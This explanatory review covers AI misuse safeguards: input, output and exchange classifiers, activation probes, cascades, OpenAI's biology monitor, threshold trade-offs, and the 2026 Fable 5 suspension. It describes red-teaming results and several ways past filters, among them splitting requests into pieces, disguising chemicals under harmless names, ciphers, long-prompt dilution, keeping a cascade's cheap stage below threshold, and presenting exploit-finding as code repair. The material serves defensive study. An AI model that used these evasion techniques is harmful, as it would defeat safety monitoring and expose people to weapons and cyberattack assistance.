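The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless answer gets scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The loss penalizes the 0.7 once when ω = 0, but counts it again at every later token when ω = 1. This more strongly discourages isolated spikes that would interrupt a harmless answer. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token at each position affects the model's weights.

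Both classifiers performed better when they predicted a next token than when they used a value head, but the researchers still used a value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained also produced better classifiers than starting from a finished chatbot. A chatbot has already been trained to treat certain content as harmful, which can conflict with the classifier's rules. For example, it may treat all discussion of explosives as forbidden, whereas these rules concern only chemical weapons.

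Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of augmentation all improved detection. In Young's tests, however, the smaller versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had higher overall accuracy. Sharma and colleagues held the false alarm rate fixed when they compared sizes, while Young used each model's default settings. Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 36 percent of harmless prompts and the 8B version blocked 3 percent, so part of the smaller model's apparent advantage at catching attacks came from flagging more prompts, whether harmful or harmless.

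### Human red-teaming of the prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months, knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. From usage logs and a survey, Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the lower end of that range.

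To count, an answer needed at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. By that standard, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gives, no report contained answers to more than five.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants rephrased a question until it looked harmless, and the answer still contained enough general science to earn points. Others asked for very long answers that happened to include many of the listed terms. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unprotected models.

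The researchers replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts to measure the effect of each layer separately. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them, partly because many participants had heavily changed the questions. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14 percent, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks, a far larger share than the general-purpose filters stopped in the tests by Chang and colleagues. The two experiments used different attacks and target models, but the comparison suggests that training a classifier for one narrow subject helps.

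The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which was too much for it to be deployed. To get a harmful answer, a participant had to write a request that looked more innocent than almost half of real users' requests. The prototype's resistance shows that filters can stop skilled attackers if the developer accepts enough false alarms, but it doesn't show whether a filter with few enough false alarms to deploy can also stop them.

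### The deployable version

Sharma and colleagues then built a second system that was practical to run. It used different rules and training data, was based on a smaller model, and protected a newer version of Claude.

| | Red-teamed prototype | Deployable version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Model used to build the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
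| Protected model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
| Attacks invented by a model in the training data | Yes | No |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Main test in the paper | People, over 3,000 hours | Automated jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success rate reduced from 86% to 4.4% |

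The automated test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get past classifiers. The researchers had removed prompts that failed to get harmful answers even from a model without safety training, so the 86 percent success rate against the unfiltered chatbot does not describe jailbreaks in general. Of the 10,000 prompts, 5,681 used techniques and transformations absent from the classifiers' augmented training data, and the guarded system refused more than 95 percent of these. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

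This is a good result, though only against static attacks. The researchers used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, so the figures may be slightly too favorable, but adjusting two thresholds leaves little room for overfitting.

The classifiers added few refusals on average. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They blocked chemistry questions more often. The chatbot itself refused 3.6 percent of chemistry questions from real users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. They also blocked 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test written for graduate-level experts, but only 1.5 percent of those in the easier MMLU.

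The researchers estimated from Anthropic's prices that the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of computation. The average prompt in their sample, including the earlier conversation, had about 19,300 tokens, and the average answer about 600. The input classifier therefore processed about 97 percent of the tokens and accounted for nearly all the extra cost.

The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but the figure of 0.38 points of extra refusals came from the later system, so the two results should not be combined. Sharma and colleagues also built an intermediate version that applied the newer methods to the prototype's subject. It refused about 1.74 percent of traffic and resisted the old red-teaming prompts even better than the prototype. But the participants had written those prompts against the prototype, so this too was a test with static attacks.

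### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic next let the public attack a system built with the newer methods. From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants who passed at least one question. These participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 chats.

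Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's technique was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last question. The other two used methods that did not count as universal under the contest rules. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

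The challenge involved a similar number of hours to the first test, but the outcomes are hard to compare because it had fewer questions, a narrower subject and different participants. The much lower refusal rate probably helped the participants, since more requests that looked harmless could get through, but comparing the two tests cannot isolate its effect.

The challenge also gave attackers advantages that they would lack in practice. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone planning a real attack would have to test the information in a laboratory. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain them against a new technique. But a real attacker could have much longer than a week and would have no reason to report what worked.

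The successful techniques included role-play, prompt injection and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Participants also used ciphers and other encodings to get answers past the output classifier, even though Anthropic had trained the input classifier to block such attempts. Each classifier received only half of the exchange, either the prompt or the answer. Anthropic's next generation of classifiers addressed this weakness by scoring the answer together with its prompt.

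## Classifiers that read the whole exchange, activation probes and cascades

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited Anthropic's use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and how the company then built a system that reads the prompt and answer together. Doing this with a language model alone required more compute, so much of the work went into reducing the compute enough to run the safeguards on all traffic.

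### Attacks that exploit separate filters

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a longer harmless text, such as program code. None of the pieces looks harmful to the input classifier, but the chatbot reassembles them when it answers. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the chatbot to write an answer that looks harmless when read without its prompt, for example by calling dangerous chemicals by the names of food flavorings.

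Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks of this kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Both attacks split up the request and disguised the answer, though either disguise could be decoded without the prompt. The model answered 74.2 percent of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3 percent under the first attack and 49 percent under the second. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so the first attack removed about 85 percent of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

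Someone trying to build a weapon would get little from a model that barely beats guessing. But the two attacks reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts, which suggested to the researchers that people could find others that reduce it even less. Zhu and colleagues later did.

### Scoring the answer with its prompt

An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. It then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes, each time with the prompt as context. The service stores the classifier's computations on the prompt, so the classifier does not have to reprocess a long prompt for every batch.

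Reading the whole exchange helps against reconstruction attacks because the chatbot often reassembles the pieces in its answer, and the result tends to look like the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. It helps against obfuscation because the classifier can read the disguised answer alongside the instructions for disguising it. The attacker now needs a disguise that the chatbot can follow but the classifier cannot, even though both have the same text.

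Anthropic used an input classifier fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku to score whole exchanges, without changing it. It replaced both of the older classifiers, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so computation rose by about 50 percent.

To compare the two designs, paid attackers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with a rubric score at least half that of the answer from a model without safeguards. Both systems had thresholds that blocked 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

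Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design and two in the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. The two systems protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, but the researchers think this made little difference because in earlier work robustness had depended mostly on the classifiers.

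### Saving computation with a cascade

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every exchange wastes computation. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. Its average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of exchanges that the cheap one passes on. In Anthropic's first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂, and f was about 10 percent. The total was therefore about 0.43 × c₂, of which the cheap classifier accounted for 77 percent.

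The first classifier uses less compute than the second, and it can raise many false alarms without bothering users because a flag only leads to a closer check. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its red-teaming data. But the second classifier never examines attacks that the first one misses, so an attacker who learns to keep the first classifier's score low can beat the whole cascade, however good the second classifier is.

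This system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. Most of the saving came from moving the more compute-intensive classifier to a newer model and optimizing how it ran, which cut computation threefold even without the lighter classifier. To save much more, Anthropic had to replace the lighter classifier, which by then used most of the remaining computation.

### How a linear probe works

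To write each token, a chatbot computes activations in every layer, and a probe reuses them. Let ψₜ be all the activations at token t, joined into one long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here w is the list of learned weights, and pₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The score zₜ, before it is converted to a probability, is called a logit. It is negative when pₜ is below 0.5 and positive when pₜ is above 0.5.

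The probe adds very little computation because the chatbot has already done most of it in turning the text into activations that represent its meaning. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A basic probe is too jumpy to use on a streaming answer, where one high score is enough to stop the text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over the last M tokens during training:

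z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

They found that averaging logits over M = 16 tokens worked best. Suppose that 15 tokens have logits of −4 and one has a logit of 8. Without averaging, the probe would give that one token a 99.97 percent probability of harm. With averaging, the logit is −3.25, and the probability is less than 4 percent. When the probe is in use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens replaces the 16-token average, so the service has to store only one number between tokens.

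### Training on labels for whole exchanges

Each exchange in the training data is labelled harmful or harmless as a whole, with no mark showing where the harm begins. For example, two users might both start by asking how insecticides affect insects, then one asks for help with a nerve agent and the other asks how farm workers can protect themselves. The shared opening is harmless, but it is labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, so the probe would treat any question about insecticides as possibly harmful.

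The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving more weight to tokens with higher scores:

loss = sum over t of wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum over all positions s of e^(z̄ₛ/τ))

where y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, BCE is the same binary cross-entropy as before, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. The researchers set τ to 1.

A simplified version of the nerve agent conversation, with only two positions, shows the effect. The position in the opening has a smoothed logit of −4, and the one in the harmful part has a logit of 3. The probe is right about both. If the positions counted equally, the loss would be 2.03, nearly all of it a penalty for calling the opening harmless. With softmax weights, the opening gets less than 0.1% of the weight and the loss is only 0.05.

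If the conversation about protecting farm workers receives the same two scores, the 3 is a false alarm. Because it gets almost all the weight, the loss is 3.05 instead of 1.53. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the probe for scoring low until evidence of harm appears, but it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

Averaging and weighting each improved detection, and using both worked best. The probe did worse with a loss that gradually shifted from the current score to the highest so far, which Sharma and colleagues had used for their output classifier.

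### Why a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks had not appeared in the training data. With activations from every layer, the probe let through about 1.4 percent of attacks, and it did worse with fewer layers. It beat the small classifier from the first cascade and nearly matched the large one, which is fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier.

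Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did, so one was more likely to catch what the other missed. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results, but weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally worked almost as well as the best weighting.

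A likely reason for the difference is that a text classifier has to work out for itself what a disguised message means. The chatbot must also understand the message to answer usefully, and the probe reads the activations in which that understanding forms. This would partly solve the problem Wei and colleagues raised, that a safeguard needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes defended better than language models against cipher attacks. But if the chatbot does not represent a request as dangerous, the probe may have little to detect.

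Anthropic's final system uses the probe as the cheap first stage of a cascade. When its score is high enough, the Haiku classifier examines the exchange, and the final logit is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. With c₁ close to zero, the cost formula gives about 0.055 × c₂. This is about an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43 × c₂, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report.

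### Comparing Anthropic's four systems

The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the older design with separate classifiers. The 95 percent confidence intervals are based on a Poisson model of the number of vulnerabilities, the usual model for rare events.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate | Relative compute | Refusals in production |
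|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute than the older design. If the older design added roughly the 23.7 percent that Sharma and colleagues estimated for theirs, the final system would add a little under 1 percent.

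The fall in vulnerabilities is much less certain, because all four intervals overlap. Overlap does not rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison of the systems is better. Attackers found 14 vulnerabilities in total in the oldest and newest systems. If both were equally vulnerable, the newest would have one or none of the 14 about 15 percent of the time, given how many queries each received, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

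Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the newer and older designs were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in favor of the newer systems would occur about 4.5 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. There is no good evidence for ranking the three newer systems. For example, even if the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade of text classifiers, attackers would have had a 48 percent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

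The real uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest, because they assume that every query has the same independent chance of revealing a vulnerability, when a few skilled people send many related queries. The campaigns also differed. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. Better-prepared attackers would make the later systems look worse, but the new questions could have been easier or harder.

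Red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No participant in the bounty program had found an attack that got past the cascade of text classifiers and answered every question in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. But a footnote in the paper says that expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks of that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that experts with better tools would also fail, and the paper gives only bounty results for the final system.

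The size of the drop in false alarms depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, which suggests a drop of almost nine tenths. But their own newer version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, and the final system's rate was about a third lower than that. The final system refused somewhat more often than either of the other two new systems.

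### Probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues studied a different weakness of probes while developing them for Google's Gemini models. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and trained most of their probes on short prompts. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a harmful request in a huge collection of harmless code.

The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 20 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with only harmless tokens. This probe missed 99 percent of long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did well on short prompts but still missed 88 percent of long attacks.

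Using the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring very high by accident, a 1,000-token prompt will trigger a false alarm about 0.1 percent of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59 percent of the time. One probe that relied on single highest scores flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

The design the researchers chose for further tests takes a weighted average within every window of ten neighboring tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. The averaging usually keeps a single odd token from standing out, while a short harmful passage still can. The table compares this design with other methods. Its attack figures are the percentage of attacks each method missed, and the last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to judge the prompt.

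| Method | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks | Attacks over several turns | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
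| Highest weighted average of ten tokens | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The new design handled long prompts almost as well as a probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train. But it missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than two fifths of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The linear probe that used its highest running average caught more of both kinds, but it flagged three quarters of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

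The researchers combined errors into one weighted average, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By that measure, the new probe's error was 2.64 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.04 percent. This weighting suits a product with few attackers and many ordinary users, but a probe can score well and still miss many attacks.

They also built a cascade that differs from Anthropic's. Very low and very high probe scores are final, and a language model judges only the prompts in between. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that such a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the low cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

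Google has since drawn on these findings to add probes for cyberattacks to its public Gemini services. The study covers only prompts, so it does not show whether the probes can catch a disguised answer partway through. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defense.

### A probe with memory

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that scores both requests and answers. They built it for Reflection AI's model Beam and designed it for agents that use software tools in long tasks. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a small internal memory at each token, so its score can depend on what happened much earlier in the task.

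They also changed the labels by having a language model divide each recorded task into chunks, such as one request or one action, and judge each chunk separately. The probe could then learn that when a harmful request is refused, only the request is harmful. Training still used a version of the softmax-weighted loss, now applied within each chunk.

The probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks in new tests, with its threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless tasks. A text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7 percent. Researchers had generally found probes less accurate than language models that read the text, but this result suggests that better training data and a probe with memory can make probes more accurate, at least for this model and subject. Running the probe reduced the service's output by 0.6 percent with 64 simultaneous users,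 though it needed an extra graphics processor.

Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that people had adapted to Beam, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent. However, the attackers had not adapted these attacks to the probe. The calculation also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the answer ended, even though a user might already have read something harmful by then.

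### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, a product launched in July 2025 that can browse the web and use software, describes a two-stage cascade. A fast classifier first checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides which category of OpenAI's biological threat policy the content belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all of the product's traffic and checks user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

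Identifying the topic of an exchange is easier than judging whether it is harmful, and an attacker cannot get past a first tier that checks for topic just by sounding well-intentioned. But this first tier sends every ordinary biology question to the second tier, and an attacker who disguises biology as another subject may avoid the second tier.

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
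| Topic classifier | Find content about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Find dangerous content within biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Recall is the share of the relevant content that a tier finds, and precision is the share of what it flags that is relevant. The reasoning monitor therefore missed about one in six dangerous examples, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by including borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic. The topic classifier's figures come from a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, so multiplying the two recalls would not give a meaningful rate for the whole system.

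Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, the UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. It had access to OpenAI's policy text and the monitor's reasoning, which an ordinary attacker would lack. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, also an outside tester, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial bypasses. It warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could become a single point of failure.

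OpenAI used the same monitor for GPT-5 in August 2025 and repeated the earlier test scores instead of testing the monitor again. New red-teaming mostly measured what the monitor added to the model's own refusals. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking the model through its API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and the company says the monitor would have blocked those.

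On a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports, which OpenAI sorted into six types. OpenAI checked ten examples of each type and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading errors, not real jailbreaks. Blocking all 58 real jailbreaks is still statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5 percent. The check also used attacks that had already happened, so it could not show what the attackers would have tried after being blocked.

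More determined testing did find ways past the safeguards. In 80 hours, FAR.AI found a possible attack on the whole system, although the attack made the model's answers substantially worse. The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's refusals without reducing its abilities. The monitor flagged the resulting content for all but one of them, which got past every layer. OpenAI was patching that jailbreak when it published the system card, and said that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account.

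OpenAI also acknowledged that users of ChatGPT agent might briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in a record of its actions, even if the monitor later blocked the final answer. For GPT-5's API, it said it might hold back answers from flagged users until the monitor had finished, and in other cases might run the monitor during generation and interrupt the answer.

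The biology safeguards were still in use in March, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) referred readers to the GPT-5 card for a description of them. By July, the company had added classifiers that read activations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these classifiers monitor the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, for sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that when a classifier flags an answer, the system pauses it while a separate check determines whether it can continue, and that this two-tier monitor now covers cybersecurity as well as biology. If so, the design resembles Anthropic's final cascade, in which a signal from the activations triggers a slower examination of the text.

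OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. The search was a partial test against the kind of automated tools that experts had used on Anthropic's earlier cascade. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company put more work into training its next model, Astra, to refuse, rather than relying on classifiers alone. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

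## Setting the threshold: missed attacks, false alarms and the Fable 5 suspension

The developer of a classifier has to choose its threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks, but also more harmless requests. The US government intervened in this choice in June 2026, when it restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because researchers had found a way past its filters.

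### How a threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. Its filter catches every attack but also blocks 0.05 percent of harmless requests, about the share of production traffic that Anthropic's cascade with a probe refused. The filter then blocks about 5,000 harmless requests along with the 100 attacks, so only about 2 percent of its blocks stop an attack. If each request came from a different account and the company closed every account after one block, it would lose 50 innocent customers for each attacker. In general,

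share of blocks that stop an attack = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of requests that are malicious, r is the share of attacks the filter catches, and f is the false positive rate. With one attack per 100,000 requests, even a filter that misses nothing needs a false positive rate of about 0.001 percent before half of its blocks are right.

Real filters also miss attacks. Suppose that harmless requests score 0 on average and attacks score 5, and that each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens to the same 10 million requests at four thresholds.

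| Threshold | Attacks missed, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that stop an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 320 | 21% |
| 3.29 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 13,500 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 228,000 | 0.04% |

Stopping the last few attacks means blocking far more harmless requests per attack. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3.29 blocks about 400 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stops. That number rises to about 4,000 when the threshold goes from 3.29 to 3, and to about 100,000 when it goes from 3 to 2.

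The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If it is 10,000 times worse, the best threshold in this example is about 3. Kramár and colleagues' measure for Gemini's probes implies the same ratio when one request in 100,000 is an attack, even though it gives the false positive rate ten times the weight of the miss rate.

A developer can also reduce the harm from each false alarm. If a flagged user gets an answer from a weaker model, and that is a tenth as bad as a refusal, the best threshold in the example falls to 2.5, and the filter interrupts about 62,000 harmless requests.

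Better training can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. If it raised the average score of attacks from 5 to 6, a threshold of 3.29 would miss fewer than one attack in 100 instead of four, and false alarms would not increase. But better training takes research, so it is slower than moving the threshold, which a developer can do in an afternoon.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it considers probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The margin catches attacks that happen to score low and gives some protection against jailbreaks. In the example above, a disguise that lowers an attack's score from 5 to 3 gets past a threshold of 4 but not one of 2.

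Anthropic's distinction between minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks depends on this margin. A minor jailbreak reaches only requests inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past it to one specific kind of dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak gets past it to a whole class.

A wider margin blocks more harmless material, so the number of reported jailbreaks can rise without the model becoming any more dangerous. The reports also become harder to interpret, because bypassing the filter is no longer evidence by itself that anyone obtained something harmful.

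### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter than weapons biology

Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask how to spread a pathogen through a city, so a filter can block the question with few false alarms. But a request to find the flaws in a program may come from the engineer who maintains it or from someone who plans to break into it, and both may use exactly the same words.

A classifier can't distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's if the two texts are identical. If one in 1,000 people who send a certain request is an attacker, the service can either block 999 defenders along with each attacker or answer them all. A larger classifier or more training data won't help, because the right decision depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, and the text may not show either.

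Blocking defenders from using a model can leave security flaws unfixed. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites Mozilla's statement that its Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model from Anthropic, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in one version of the browser.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 divide requests into four categories, which Anthropic described when the model returned in July.

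| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attacks that test a system's defenses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
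| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from errors |

Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses. Defenders regularly practice evading detection, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with it because the technique is so common in the real attacks it sees. The boundary between the two dual-use categories moves over time. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find belongs in the high-risk category, but once other widely available models can find it, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it.

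Biology research unrelated to weapons can also have dual uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic had long blocked only a small selection of questions about biological weapons. Because Fable 5 could help with advanced research, Anthropic was no longer confident that this was enough, and it launched the model with almost all biology blocked.

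### The release and suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organizations that defend important software. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It also gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models.

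When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5, and the service told the user. Anthropic used this fallback for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for suspected attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. It admitted at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal, but it preferred to release the model with them rather than delay it until they were refined.

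Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way past the cybersecurity filters. The technique used the overlap between attack and defense by presenting the search for flaws as ordinary code repair. Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

After learning of the report, the government issued an export-control directive on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the United States had never before used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

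Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the report and trained a new classifier against the reported behavior. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and Anthropic says the responses that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99 percent figure is a result for a static attack, since it applies to one known technique.

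The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How serious the bypass was

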